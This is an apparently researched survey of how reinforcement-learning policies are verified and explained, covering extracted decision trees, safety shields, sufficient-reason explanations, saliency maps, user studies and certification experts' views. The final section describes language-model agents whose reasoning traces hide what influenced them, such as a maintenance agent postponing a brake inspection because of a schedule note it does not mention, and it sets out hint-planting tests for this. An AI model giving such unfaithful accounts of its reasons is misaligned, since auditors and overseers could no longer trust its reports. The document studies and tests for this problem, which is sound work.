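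The most instructive result came from a simplified Pong, in which a paddle guards the bottom of the screen and the ball bounces off the other three sides. A tree with 31 nodes played perfectly in 50 test games. Bastani and colleagues then tried to prove that it never loses by showing that a ball starting in the upper half of the screen always gets back there within 40 steps. The verifier found a counterexample. If the ball started near the edge, the paddle swung back and forth and could miss it. They traced the failure to a region where the tree took a clearly bad action, added a test at the top of the tree to correct it, and proved that the repaired tree never loses. Repairing a network this precisely would have been much harder.

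According to a footnote, the original network did not have this fault, although it may have had others. The tree had learned to play as well as the network, but it could lose in a way that the network did not. The network can just as easily have a fault that the tree lacks, and a proof about the tree would not reveal it.

The proof covers the deployed system only if the tree itself is deployed. Suppose a manufacturer leaves the network in the car and gives the certifier a verified tree that agrees with it in 99.9% of test states. The certifier knows that the tree never does anything forbidden, but she doesn't know what the network does in the remaining 0.1%, which may well include the rare situations that worry her most. To extend the proof to the network, an engineer would have to show that the network never departs from the tree in a way that matters, which would require verifying the network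 itself. Trust in a tree used only as a surrogate has to come from tests of its fidelity and its usefulness to people.

Even a deployed tree is guaranteed to have only the property that somebody proved. Bastani and colleagues proved, for a simplified version of the physics, that the cart-pole tree keeps the pole up for ten steps, which is a fifth of a second in the standard version of the task.

König, Marton and colleagues (2026), in *VESPA*, extended the check to 200 steps. They trained new cart-pole trees, some with VIPER and some with a more recent method, and picked six with nearly perfect scores. All six passed for ten steps, but none passed for 200, and the verifier could confirm one for only 27. A failed proof may be a false alarm, as with networks, but they found real failures for two of the trees. One of these failed from 12 of 100 million sampled starting positions. By the rule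 of three, a tester would need about 25 million failure-free runs to show that the rate was lower than that.

VESPA also uses the failures to improve the tree. Like the tools for networks, the verifier tracks the set of reachable states from step to step, but it cuts the set along the tree's thresholds so that each piece has a single action. If a piece reaches a forbidden state, the program traces it back several steps and retrains the tree from there. On cart-pole, the average number of proved steps rose from 64 to at least 93, compared with 85 when the retraining ignored the counterexamples. On a second task, where a car must rock its way out of a valley, 53 of 60 runs ended with a proof for all 200 steps and every starting position. Only 46 did when the retraining ignored the counterexamples, so most of the benefit on this task came from alternating training with verification.

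Although cart-pole has only four state variables, no cart-pole tree reached 200 proved steps, usually because the verifier ran out of memory. The average score fell from 496 to 423. Long sequences are also difficult for network verifiers, and *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) uses the number of steps covered as one of three ways to classify them.

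### Trees small enough to read

*Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) argues that VIPER's trees are often too large for people to work through. Size is less of a problem for an investigator explaining a single Pong action, who follows at most 16 tests from the top of the 769-node tree to a leaf. A certifier who wants to understand the whole policy has to consider all 385 leaves.

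Several newer tools produce much smaller trees by giving up a controlled amount of performance. Kinská, Křetínský and colleagues (2026), in *dtControl 2+ε*, guarantee that

$$|V^{T} - V| \le \varepsilon,$$

where $V$ is the best achievable result from the starting state, $V^{T}$ is the tree's result, and the user chooses $\varepsilon$. In their example, a robot on a hillside has to reach a repair site without hitting an obstacle, and each move carries a 10% chance of sliding south instead. An exact tree for the best controller has 33 nodes. Leaving out situations that the robot never meets reduces it to 21 without any loss. If the user accepts a success probability up to 0.001 below the best, five nodes are enough. The robot goes up to the top edge, then right, then down.

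This is an excellent explanation, and completely faithful because the tree controls the robot. But the tool made it short by removing precautions against repeated slides into an obstacle. A loss of 0.001 could mean one more failed mission per thousand, which would be far too many for an aircraft. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, nearly half of the benchmarks needed only a single node, so one preferred action was good enough almost everywhere, probably because those benchmarks are easy at that tolerance. Kinská and colleagues also note that comprehensibility depends on how complicated each test is as well as on the number of nodes.

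Andriushchenko, Češka and colleagues (2025) report a similar result in *Small Decision Trees for MDPs with Deductive Synthesis*. They shrank the tree for a model with 1.5 million states by 90% and lost 1% of the best performance. Both tools need a complete model of the task, including the probability of every outcome, which engineers can write for a robot on a grid but nobody has for a city street.

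### How a shield decides what to block

A shield lets the network choose actions but removes some of its options. Only the shield needs a safety proof, so the network can be any size. As König and colleagues point out, this moves the verification problem to the shield, which must then stay in place as long as the agent is in use.

Shields are usually lookup tables with an entry for every state, and these are nearly as hard to read as a network. Rieder, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, turn the table into a set of decision trees. They start from a world model, which is a Markov decision process containing whatever matters for safety, and a rule such as "never hit another vehicle". The risk of a state $s$ is the lowest achievable probability of breaking the rule within the next $h$ steps:

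$$\text{risk}(s,h) = \min_{\pi} P_{\pi}(\text{violation within } h \text{ steps from } s).$$

The risk of an action $a$ is the average risk of the states it may lead to, weighted by their probabilities:

$$\text{risk}(s,a,h) = \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\,\text{risk}(s',h-1).$$

The risk of an action is the probability of a violation if the agent takes that action and then behaves as safely as possible. Suppose a car that holds its current speed has a 0.9 probability of reaching a state from which it can certainly stop, and a 0.1 probability of reaching one where even the best braking fails half the time. The risk of holding speed is $0.9 \times 0 + 0.1 \times 0.5 = 0.05$. The engineer sets a threshold $\varepsilon$, and an action counts as safe if its risk is at most $\varepsilon$. Holding speed would count as safe at a threshold of 0.075 but not at 0.01.

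The threshold divides the states into four classes.

| Class | Definition | What the shield allows |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | Every action is within the threshold | Everything |
| Critical | Some actions are within it and others are not | Only the actions within it |
| Dangerous | Every action exceeds it, but nothing has gone wrong yet | Only the least risky action |
| Unsafe | The rule is already broken | Nothing |

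The definition assumes that the agent will behave as safely as possible after the present action. If the threshold is above zero, however, the agent may take another permitted risk at the next step, and these risks can accumulate. Ten actions that each carry an independent 5% chance of disaster would all pass at a threshold of 0.075, but the chance that at least one causes disaster is $1 - 0.95^{10}$, or about 40%.

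*Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (2026) shows that when outcomes are uncertain, no shield can combine the strongest guarantee of safety with the strongest guarantee of freedom for the agent. One compromise is a shield that tracks the risk the agent has already taken and starts to intervene when the total becomes too high. To explain why such a shield blocked an action, an engineer would also have to describe what the agent did earlier.

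### Three levels of explanation

In an example by Rieder and colleagues, a car is at position 3 and an obstacle is at position 7, 4 metres away. The car tries to hold its speed, the shield blocks this, and an operator asks why.

Level 1 explains why the situation is risky. Engineers build one decision tree in advance that sorts every state into the four classes, and the tests along a state's path through the tree explain its class. Here, the state is critical because the distance is between 3 and 10 metres.

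Level 2 explains which actions the shield allows. While the system is running, a program builds a smaller tree for the states that share a Level 1 leaf. This tree shows that braking is the only safe action because the distance is less than 5 metres. If the distance were greater, the car could also hold its speed.

Level 3 explains what would happen if the car took the blocked action. If the car held its speed, it would move to position 5, with the obstacle still at 7. Even if it then braked, its distance to the obstacle would fall to zero within two steps.

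When outcomes are random, Level 3 collects the most likely sequences that start with the blocked action, continue with the safest behaviour and still end in a violation. It stops once their combined probability is high enough to justify the block. In one test, an agent had to cross a slippery frozen lake without falling into a hole. The shield blocked a move north because the sequences had a combined probability of 0.08, above the threshold of 0.075. An operator could see from these numbers that the block was only narrowly justified.

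Rieder and colleagues train the Level 1 tree until it classifies every state in the model correctly. Within the model, then, an explanation of why a state is risky always matches the shield. This is a much stronger guarantee than a high fidelity score.

### Smaller trees and what they leave out

The highway tests required a car to keep 20 metres from other vehicles, with a threshold of zero. In the hardest case, with three lanes and variable speed, the shield's table had 232,216 entries, and the same shield as a single tree had 555 nodes. In the layered version, the Level 1 tree had 57 nodes and the Level 2 trees averaged about 45.

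| Scenario | Entries in the table | One tree (nodes) | Level 1 tree | Level 2 trees, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two lanes, fixed speed | 358 | 7 | 7 | 3 |
| Two lanes, variable speed | 3,553 | 113 | 9 | 33 |
| Three lanes, fixed speed | 8,355 | 18 | 17 | 2.5 |
| Three lanes, variable speed | 232,216 | 555 | 57 | 45.1 |
| Aircraft taxiing | 1,105 | 39 | 21 | 6 |

Most of the reduction comes from using a tree, rather than from layering it. The layers help an operator who asks about one situation, since she needs only the Level 1 tree and one Level 2 tree, but they may not help a certifier who has to review everything. A binary tree with 57 nodes has 29 leaves, and if a dozen of these were critical, their Level 2 trees would bring the total to about 600 nodes. The averages also include some large trees. With two lanes and variable speed, one Level 2 tree had 81 nodes and the rest were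 small.

Nobody has shown that people understand these trees. Rieder and colleagues measure explainability by the number of nodes and leave a user study to future work. Some of the trees are small only because engineers supplied tests such as "distance left after accelerating", which stands for a calculation with several variables. A reader has to understand that calculation as well as the tree.

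The guarantee also depends on the world model. With three lanes and variable speed, the shielded car crashed a few times during training, although the threshold was zero. Rieder and colleagues attribute the crashes to inaccuracies in the model. The explanations would have been wrong in the same places, because they come from the same model.

A more basic limit is that a shield explains the constraint on the agent, but often not the agent's choice. At 4 metres from the obstacle, the constraint also explains the choice, because braking is the only action left. At 6 metres, the car may brake or hold its speed. If it brakes, the shield's trees show that both actions were allowed, but not why the car braked.

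This would still help in the case of the car that braked for a shop sign's reflection. If its shield had logged the state as safe and allowed every action, an investigator would know that the hard braking came from the network and could look there for the cause. But if the shield relied on a camera system that misclassified the reflection as a person, the shield would have forced the car to brake. The Level 1 explanation would then be that a pedestrian was 4 metres ahead, which would correctly state why the shield forced the braking even though no pedestrian was there.

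### Reasons that guarantee the action

Shields and extracted trees both require engineers to add or replace a component. A logically sufficient reason applies to the network itself. It is a set of input features that guarantees the action whatever values the other features take. For a network $N$ and an actual input $v$, Bassan, Amir and colleagues (2023), in *Formally Explaining Neural Networks within Reactive Systems*, define a set of features $E$ as an explanation if

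$$\text{for every input } x:\quad \big(x_i = v_i \text{ for all } i \in E\big) \;\Rightarrow\; N(x) = N(v).$$

The set of all features always satisfies the guarantee, so the useful explanations are the small ones. An explanation is minimal if removing any one of its features breaks the guarantee. It is minimum if no other explanation has fewer features.

A driving policy might have three yes-or-no inputs for whether a person is ahead, whether the distance is short, and whether there is a bright patch on the road. It has learned to brake if a person is ahead at a short distance, or if there is a bright patch. When all three inputs are "yes", the car brakes. "Person ahead" and "short distance" are together a sufficient reason, because the car would brake with or without the patch. This reason is minimal, since neither feature is enough alone. But "bright patch" is also sufficient, and it is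 the minimum explanation because it uses only one feature.

Both explanations are provably true, but only one reveals the fault. Which one the engineer gets may depend on the order of the search. The usual method starts with all the features and tries to drop them one at a time, using a verifier to check each time whether the action could now change. If the search tries to drop the bright patch first, it succeeds and ends with the person and the distance, whereas if it starts with the person, it ends with the bright patch. An auditor should therefore ask for the minimum explanation, or preferably for every minimal one. Proving that a reason is sufficient does not show that it is the only reason, or that a person would think it a good one.

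A padded explanation can also hide the fault. Senthilkumar (2026), in *Procedure without Judgment*, trained language models to explain the decisions of access-control policies, which are rules about who may do what. The policies had only three to ten features, so a program could check every explanation exactly. On three public policies, 94% to 98% of the explanations were sufficient, but the share that were minimal fell by 29 to 44 percentage points. In the braking example, a padded explanation that listed all three inputs would be correct, but it would make the bright patch look like a harmless detail.

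### Sufficient reasons for a sequence of actions

To explain an agent's actions, Bassan and colleagues look for features at each step that together guarantee the whole sequence. They can use facts about how the world changes to keep the explanation short. For example, if the agent's destination never moves, fixing its position at the first step also fixes it at every later step.

The direct method copies the network once for each step and treats the copies as one large network, which quickly becomes too slow. Explaining each step separately is fast but ignores the connections between steps, so the explanations are several times longer than necessary. The best method looks for small changes that would alter an action, works backwards to check whether earlier steps could have led to them, and then finds the smallest set of features that rules them all out.

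Bassan and colleagues tested this on two navigation tasks, with a time limit of three hours per step. On a 10-by-10 grid, the backward method found a minimum explanation in 99.7% of cases, in 39 seconds on average, while the direct method succeeded in 30%. For a wheeled robot, the backward method succeeded in 97% of cases and took about four and a half minutes, while the direct method succeeded in 27%. In one explanation, five of the 64 input values over eight steps were enough to guarantee the agent's entire path, and four of the five came from the first step.

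They also tested LIME and SHAP, two popular methods that score how strongly each input affected an output, and let these methods pick the same number of features. The selected features guaranteed single actions in between 2% and 23% of cases, and never guaranteed sequences of six steps or more. The comparison is somewhat unfair because neither method tries to find sufficient sets, but it shows that an auditor can't treat the highest-scoring features as a guarantee.

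These networks were tiny. The grid agents' networks had eight inputs and two layers of 8 neurons, and the robots' had nine inputs and two layers of 32. Researchers have scaled much further with classifiers that handle one image at a time. *FAME* (Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2026) explains a traffic-sign classifier in 7 seconds using about 322 features, where the best earlier method needed 185 seconds and 338 features. For handwritten digits, a minimal explanation had about 114 of the 784 pixels on average.

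A list of 322 features is hard to use. The guarantee for the traffic signs is also much weaker than the one in the braking example, because it holds only while each of the other features changes by no more than about 1% of its range. If somebody proved this way that a set of pixels was enough to make the car brake, the proof would not cover the same street without the reflection. To find out what the car would do there, an engineer would still have to edit the recording and run the policy again.

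## How accurate and useful are the other explanations of trained policies?

Engineers also use explanation methods that come with no proof, because these work on networks far too large for a verifier, and some require only the ability to run the policy. An explanation may be wrong about the agent, or people may misread a correct one. Researchers have tested for both problems, mostly on agents that play games.

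### How the common methods work

The usual way to make a saliency map is to blur a small region of the image, run the policy again and measure how far its scores for the possible actions move. If $z(s)$ is the list of scores for the original image and $z(s_i)$ is the list after blurring region $i$, the brightness of that region on the map is

$$S_i = \lVert z(s) - z(s_i) \rVert.$$

Other versions hide a whole object, or calculate from the weights how sensitive the scores are to each pixel.

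Feature attribution gives each input a number for its share in the decision. LIME makes many altered copies of the input, runs the model on them and fits a simple weighted sum to the results, with the weights as the explanation. SHAP uses a rule from game theory for dividing a payout among partners. In principle, it adds the inputs in every possible order and credits each one with the average change it makes to the output.

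These methods can disagree even when every calculation is correct. For example, the policy described earlier brakes if a person is ahead and the distance is short, or if there is a bright patch on the road. In this case, all three inputs are "yes", and the car brakes.

| Input | Change in output if only this input becomes "no" | SHAP score |
|---|---|---|
| Person ahead | 0 | 1/6 |
| Short distance | 0 | 1/6 |
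| Bright patch | 0 | 2/3 |

Changing any one input makes no difference, because the other two still make the car brake. A map made by hiding one input at a time would therefore be blank. SHAP gives the patch two-thirds of the credit, because the patch triggers the braking in four of the six possible orders of adding the inputs. The SHAP scores would therefore lead an auditor to suspect the patch, which the blank map would not.

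Reward decomposition explains an action by its expected results. Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, describe an agent that learns a separate forecast $Q_c$ for each type of reward $c$ and chooses the action with the highest total:

$$Q(s,a) = \sum_c Q_c(s,a).$$

A driving agent might predict that braking will lose 5 points for progress and 10 for collisions, and that holding its speed will gain 2 points for progress but lose 40 for collisions. The totals are −15 and −38, so it brakes. A bar chart of the four numbers shows that the agent brakes because of the predicted collision penalty. The chart is faithful, since the agent acts on the sum of the bars, but it wouldn't show if a reflection had caused the agent to predict a collision. Developers also have to build the separate predictions into the agent before training it.

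A counterfactual explanation describes a small change to the situation that would have led to a different action. For the simple braking policy, the smallest such change is to remove both the bright patch and the person, or both the patch and the short distance. An engineer can check this by running the policy on the altered input. With camera images, however, the search for a small change may produce an image that would not occur on a real street.

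Behaviour summaries are short clips of an agent at important moments. As Milani and colleagues explain, a method called HIGHLIGHTS ranks moments by the gap between the agent's best and worst options:

$$I(s) = \max_a Q(s,a) - \min_a Q(s,a).$$

This is almost the same quantity that VIPER uses to weight its training data. If the agent's forecasts miss a danger, all its actions seem about equally good, and the summary may omit the moment that a safety reviewer needs to see.

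Imitation surrogates include the extracted decision trees described earlier. Milani and colleagues caution that such a copy learns only from states that came up while the original was running, so it may not generalize to new ones.

### Tests of faithfulness

Doubts about saliency maps began with image classifiers. In 2018, Adebayo and colleagues replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer, and made new maps. A faithful map should change drastically once the learned weights are gone. Some popular methods produced nearly the same map as before, which means they were largely tracing the edges of objects in the image.

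Developers can also deliberately fool LIME and SHAP. Both methods run the model on altered inputs, which often look unlike real ones. Slack and colleagues showed in 2020 that a developer can train a model to detect the altered inputs. The model uses a forbidden feature on real inputs and a harmless one on altered inputs, so the harmless one appears in the explanation. Fresz and colleagues cite this work when they warn that a malicious developer may be able to produce almost any explanation with established methods.

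Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, examined how researchers used saliency maps to explain agents. In a pool of 90 papers, they found 46 claims that relied on such maps, only three of which had further experimental support. They then tested three claims of their own, using versions of Atari games that let them move objects instead of blurring pixels.

In Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks. Trained agents often open a tunnel through the wall of bricks, and the saliency map is bright around the tunnel. Atrey and colleagues moved the tunnel to test whether this brightness meant that the agent aims at tunnels. The bright patch faded when they shifted the tunnel to the left and grew stronger when they shifted it to the right, so the agent had apparently not learned a general rule about tunnels.

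The other two claims concerned Amidar, a game similar to Pac-Man. The on-screen score was often as bright on the map as the player. Atrey and colleagues froze the score, randomised it, kept resetting it to zero or made it count down. The agent then played worse, by amounts that depended on the change, but the score's brightness barely changed. They had also noticed that enemies seemed brighter when they were close to the player, but moving the enemies nearer or farther away made almost no difference.

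These results count more against the interpretations than against the maps. The map of Amidar correctly showed that the score affected the agent, since tampering with the score hurt the agent's play, but it couldn't show how the agent used the score. Atrey and colleagues conclude that saliency maps can help explore hypotheses but cannot establish an explanation by themselves, which still seems right.

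Researchers have since tried to measure faithfulness. According to *A Survey on Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), the common approach is to remove whatever an explanation marks as critical and give the explanation a higher score the further the agent's performance falls. But removing part of an image may harm performance simply because the altered image is unlike anything in the agent's training. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) breaks each of the many competing criteria down into the comparisons it makes, how it assesses them and how it combines the results. It starts from the observation that existing criteria rank the same explanations differently. A manufacturer could therefore pick whichever criterion favours its method, unless the assessor fixes one in advance.

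Kim, Mun and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Faithful Agentic XAI*, used a more direct test, checking whether a reader can predict from an explanation what the agent will do. They trained three policies for the survival game Crafter. One earned extra reward for progress towards diamonds, another for hoarding items, and the third lost reward for attacking monsters. For each of 41 situations, a language model read an explanation of the policy's behaviour and used it to make five predictions, each about what the policy would do after a particular edit to the situation. Kim and colleagues then made the edits and ran the policy.

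Predictions based on the raw output of SHAP, a counterfactual search and HIGHLIGHTS were correct 20% of the time. When a language model selected from such tools and turned the results into prose, the text scored 0.99 out of 1 for both fluency and relevance, but only 17% of the predictions were correct.

The figure rose to 46% when the system tested the claims in its draft and deleted or rewrote those that failed. For example, if the draft said that the policy was making a pickaxe to get iron, the system could remove the iron from the scene and check whether the policy still made the pickaxe. The figure was 18% when the language model reconsidered its draft without running the policy.

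These percentages are useful for comparing methods, but they aren't the share of true statements in an explanation. Each explanation led to different predictions, some easier than others, and no people took part. Kim and colleagues also found that a language model with no explanation tools scored 74% on three standard data sets about diabetes, credit and reoffending, where guessing would score 50%. The classifiers behaved much as anyone would expect, so general knowledge was enough to predict them. A good test of faithfulness therefore needs agents that do something unexpected, such as braking for reflections.

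### What 99% agreement leaves out

The usual score for a surrogate is its fidelity, which is the share of visited states in which surrogate and agent choose the same action. Over $N$ visited states, with $\pi$ for the agent's policy and $\hat\pi$ for the surrogate, it is

$$F = \frac{\text{number of states } s_t \text{ with } \hat\pi(s_t) = \pi(s_t)}{N}.$$

A driving agent that makes ten decisions a second makes 36,000 an hour. At 99% fidelity, the surrogate differs from it in about 360 of them. These differences hardly matter if they are slight changes in steering on an empty road, but fidelity weights all states equally. If a near-collision takes up ten seconds of the hour, or 100 decisions, the surrogate could be wrong about every one of them and still have a fidelity of 99.7%.

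Surrogates are also likely to do worst in emergencies, because emergencies are rare in the records they learn from. An assessor should therefore ask for a separate measure of fidelity in dangerous states. By the rule of three, to show with 95% confidence that the surrogate and the policy disagree in fewer than 1% of emergencies, a tester needs about 300 separate emergencies without a mismatch. Ordinary driving won't supply that many, so the tester would have to simulate them.

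Real surrogates often fall far short of 99%. *xSRL* (Shefin, Le and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that groups an agent's states into clusters and draws them as a graph, with arrows for the actions that lead from one cluster to another. The graph also shows estimated future reward and the estimated risk of breaking a safety rule. In a simulated navigation task, the graph correctly predicted 63% of an ordinary agent's actions. This fell to 43% when an attacker interfered with the agent, and to between 32% and 34% for three agents with added safety mechanisms. The graphs were therefore least accurate for the agents a certifier would be most likely to see. Shefin and colleagues report an error below 33.5% in the risk estimates, but their results show this for only one of the five agents. For the others, the error was between 43% and 63%.

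A graph like this may still give a useful overview of where an agent goes and where it runs into trouble, but it is a poor explanation of why the agent took any particular action.

### Do people judge agents better with explanations?

Anderson and colleagues ran one of the first controlled studies, with 124 people who had no training in AI. The participants watched an agent play a simple strategy game in which it repeatedly chose one of several objects to attack. One group saw only the game, and the other three also saw saliency maps, reward bars, or both. At each of 14 decisions, people predicted the agent's choice before seeing the explanation. At the end they described how the agent made decisions.

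Only the group with both kinds of explanation described the agent significantly better than the group with none. Its predictions showed no such advantage, so people who can describe an agent in general terms evidently can't always predict what it will do. No group improved as the session went on, and at three of the 14 decisions the people with both explanations did worst and those with none did best. Some people with both explanations complained of too much information, and that group ran out of time more often than the other three combined.

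*Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022) found that reward bars helped people judge an agent's preferences in both a driving task and Pac-Man. HIGHLIGHTS clips helped only in Pac-Man, and adding them to the bars brought little further benefit.

*A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification* (Towers, Du and colleagues, 2025) uses a task closer to an audit. The researchers trained four agents to play Ms. Pacman with different goals: eating dots, eating energy pills and ghosts, surviving, or losing a life as fast as possible. A hundred people saw a moment of play with an explanation and had to choose which of the four goals the agent had. Random guessing would be right 25% of the time.

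| What people saw | Correct answers | Correct when "very confident" |
|---|---|---|
| Video of the agent in a similar situation during training | 53.0% | 60.3% |
| Forecast of rewards over the next 40 steps | 34.9% | 35.5% |
| Description of the next action in words | 28.7% | 20.8% |
| Saliency map | 22.5% | 24.4% |

Only the video, a method Towers and colleagues had developed themselves, was clearly better than guessing for all four goals. The reward forecast did well only for the goal of losing a life, because no other goal had negative rewards. People shown saliency maps most often thought that the agent trying to lose a life was trying to eat dots. An auditor who made the same mistake would approve a self-destructive agent as normal. Asking people how well they understood an explanation would not have revealed the problem, because their ratings did not match their accuracy.

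The user study of xSRL was larger but less informative. Shefin and colleagues recruited 270 people and divided them into nine groups of 30, one for each combination of three explanation types and three safety mechanisms. Each person watched videos of the navigation agent and answered questions about what it would do in a risky state, why it had acted as it did and whether it would reach its goal safely. They did this for an unprotected agent under attack and for one with a safety mechanism.

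For the unprotected agents, people who saw only risk and reward values for single moments were right 48% of the time, compared with 60% for those who saw a graph of the whole policy and 60% for those who saw the full xSRL explanation, which combines the two. For the protected agents, people were right 77% of the time with the full explanation and 74% with the graph alone, a difference of about ten answers in 270. A gap this small could easily be due to chance, though Shefin and colleagues take it as confirmation that combining the two works best. They describe no group without explanations, so the study can't show how much people learned from the explanations and how much from the videos.

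Even a completely precise statement of how an agent must behave can mislead its readers. *STL* (Siu, Leahy and Mann, 2023) tested signal temporal logic, a notation for rules about what must happen and when, such as "stay out of this area for the next ten seconds". Researchers often call such specifications interpretable. Siu and colleagues found 25 papers that made such claims, none of which had tested them on people other than the authors.

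In one study, 62 people checked rules for a robot team in a game of capture the flag. Each person saw 30 cases and decided whether every plan that obeyed the rules would win, some would lose, or no plan could satisfy the rules. On average, 45% of the answers were correct, compared with the 33% expected from guessing. Writing the rules as plain text or as a decision tree instead of a formula made no significant difference.

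People did well on valid rules, but when the rules allowed the team to lose, they were wrong more often than right, which is the dangerous kind of error. Siu and colleagues suspect that people stopped looking once they found one winning plan. The 13 participants who already knew formal methods scored somewhat better, but they were just as confident when they were wrong. The game was new to everyone, so professional certifiers with practice on their own systems may do better. Still, the study suggests that people who check the properties behind a proof tend to approve them too easily.

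Pilots and other users have to decide whether to accept a system's recommendations. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) defines over-reliance as accepting incorrect advice and under-reliance as rejecting correct advice. In an experiment reported in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding explanations raised the acceptance of correct advice from 69.9% to 74.6%. When the advice was wrong, people overrode it in 40.0% of cases without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could be due to chance. The explanations therefore gave no measurable help in catching the system's errors, which matters more for a safety case than accepting correct advice.

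The design of an explanation affects how much people over-rely on a system's suggestions. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) reviews research in which explanations increased trust in right and wrong suggestions alike, while links to sources had a more balanced effect. Easily understood explanations reduced over-reliance, as did interfaces that made people think before accepting a suggestion, though users liked these interfaces less. *Show me the evidence* (2026) distinguishes remedies that get people to weigh the evidence themselves from those that help them understand the system. All this work concerns advice that people have time to consider.

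### What certification experts think

Between January and March 2024, Fresz and colleagues interviewed 15 experts who knew both explanation methods and AI certification about whether the former could help with the latter. All the experts came from or lived in Germany, Austria or Switzerland, and the researchers found them through their own networks. The interviews covered machine learning in general rather than trained policies specifically. Because the sample is small, they are better evidence of practitioners' experiences than of how common their views are.

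All 15 experts thought transparency was important, but most said it was poorly integrated into development. Customers who commission an AI system often don't see enough value in explanations to pay for them. Without clear guidance on which method suits which purpose, developers tend to choose what is easy to install. Many use SHAP for this reason, although the experts knew its weaknesses and were sceptical of its results.

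Several projects had nevertheless found real problems through explanations, such as errors in an image application and bias in a system that handled text. In another project, explanations revealed new groupings in the data that specialists considered sensible. Other explanations were too complicated for the people who received them. Methods that worked on images gave nothing useful for measurements over time, so they may also fail for agents that depend on such data. Counterfactuals failed in one project because too many of the inputs were impossible to change or too sensitive to mention.

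The experts criticized the idea that explanations create user trust. If a user doesn't understand the explanation method either, she has to trust two black boxes instead of one. The problem gets worse when different methods explain the same decision differently. One expert suggested training users in both AI and explanation methods. Others pointed out that doctors and other specialists want explanations only in particular cases and have little time to study them.

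Nearly all the experts either did not believe that explainability could truly be measured or thought that measuring it would at least require user studies. This is a problem for a regulator who wants "appropriate" transparency, and many of the experts called for definite requirements. Two doubted that technical standards bodies should settle the matter, because how much explanation society should demand is largely a political question.

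Eight of the 15 expected explanation methods to have a medium impact on certification, six expected a low or low-to-medium impact, and one expected a higher one. The more favourable group argued that certification exists to prevent harmful defects, so it should include tools that find defects, alongside testing and human inspectors. The sceptics thought that certification would rely mainly on performance thresholds, or that explanation methods would never be reliable enough for complex systems. Many of them thought formal verification and better estimates of uncertainty were more promising.

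Two experts raised a more basic problem. Certifiers check whether a manufacturer's evidence conforms to the relevant standard, but they assume the evidence is correct and have no procedure for verifying it. This works fairly well for a wiring diagram or a record of crash tests, where an error usually means carelessness or fraud. But an explanation method can produce false evidence even when everyone involved is honest. For example, a manufacturer could submit a hundred saliency maps in the required format that all highlight pedestrians, for a car that actually brakes in response to reflections. Fresz and colleagues ask whether manufacturers must then guarantee that their explanations are correct, or whether certifiers must learn to examine how an explanation was produced. They consider such a guarantee hardly possible at present.

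### What would make the evidence acceptable

The best defence of these methods is that they can find faults without being complete, or even very faithful. *Evaluating RL Explainability Methods by How Much They Help Fix Bugs* (Rachum, Amitai and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2021 study in which non-experts looked for a flaw in an agent that played Space Invaders. The researchers had hidden the position of its own ship from the agent. Seeing counterfactual images raised the share of people who identified the flaw from 57% to 90%.

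In Anderson and colleagues' experiment, the agent wrongly predicted penalties for hitting its own side, even when it attacked enemies. The eight people who noticed this had all seen the reward bars.

When an explanation leads someone to suspect a fault, an engineer can check for it by running the agent. If the explanation was wrong, the engineer has lost only an afternoon. An unreliable method that sometimes points to a real fault is therefore worth having for finding faults, and certifiers have no reason to discourage this use.

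It is much harder to use an explanation as evidence that there is no fault. A clean review is only as good as the reviewers' chance of noticing a fault that is there. Suppose one agent in five has a serious fault and that reviewers never raise a false alarm. If they catch 57% of faults, an agent that passes still has about a 10% chance of being faulty:

$$\frac{0.2 \times 0.43}{0.2 \times 0.43 + 0.8} \approx 0.10.$$

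If they catch 90%, the chance falls to about 2%. So a manufacturer that wants credit for a clean review should show how often its method finds planted faults in agents and situations like those under review. It should also report false alarms on sound agents.

Rachum and colleagues propose a benchmark along these lines. They would break agents deliberately, for example by making a temperature sensor in a data centre read 5°C too high, or by training a cooling agent on summer weather and then running it in winter. A language model that writes code would use an explanation method to investigate and repair each agent, and the method's score would be the repaired agent's performance. They have not yet published results. A method that helps a language model may not help a human engineer, although language models now do much of this kind of work.

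Rachum and colleagues include a comparison that many studies lack, in which the investigator gets no explanation method. Two benchmarks they cite justify including it. In the first, from 2023, none of the explanation methods did better than giving no explanation. In the second, from 2026, most methods that look inside a language model did no better than questioning it at the same cost. If ordinary testing finds the planted faults just as often without an explanation, the explanation adds nothing to the safety case.

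A certifier also needs some protection against explanations that are wrong or rigged. One expert whom Fresz and colleagues interviewed wanted developers to document the assumptions behind each method. With that documentation, the certifier would at least know where to look. After the manufacturer has fixed the method and the model, she could also choose the test cases herself and run the released version of the policy on them. Each explanation should include a claim that such a run could contradict, for example that the car brakes for pedestrians and not for anything else in the scene.

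## Can an agent's own account of its reasons serve as audit evidence?

Language-model agents can give an account of their reasons in plain sentences, both in their reasoning traces (or chains of thought) and in answers to later questions. No other type of learned agent produces anything as close to the self-explanation auditors ask for.

Suppose an airline uses a language-model agent to schedule maintenance. The agent reads a work order about a worn brake, postpones the inspection, and explains in its trace that the wear is within limits. The work order also contains a planner's note that the airline needs the aircraft on Friday. If the agent would have ordered the inspection had the note been absent, the trace is unfaithful, even if the explanation sounds sensible.

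### Planting a hint

Researchers create this situation deliberately to test whether a model reports what influenced it:

1. Ask the model a question and record its answer.
2. Ask again with a hint that favours a different answer, such as a remark that the user believes it.
3. Keep the cases in which the model switches to the hinted answer.
4. Check whether its reasoning mentions the hint as a reason.

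The score is

$$\frac{\text{switched answers whose reasoning credits the hint}}{\text{all answers that the hint switched}}.$$

If 200 of 1,000 answers switch and the written reasoning cites the hint as a reason in 80 of them, the score is 40%. But models can answer the same question differently from one run to the next. If 20 of the 200 would have switched anyway, the hint caused only 180 switches and the score is about 44%. A careful tester therefore also repeats the questions without a hint.

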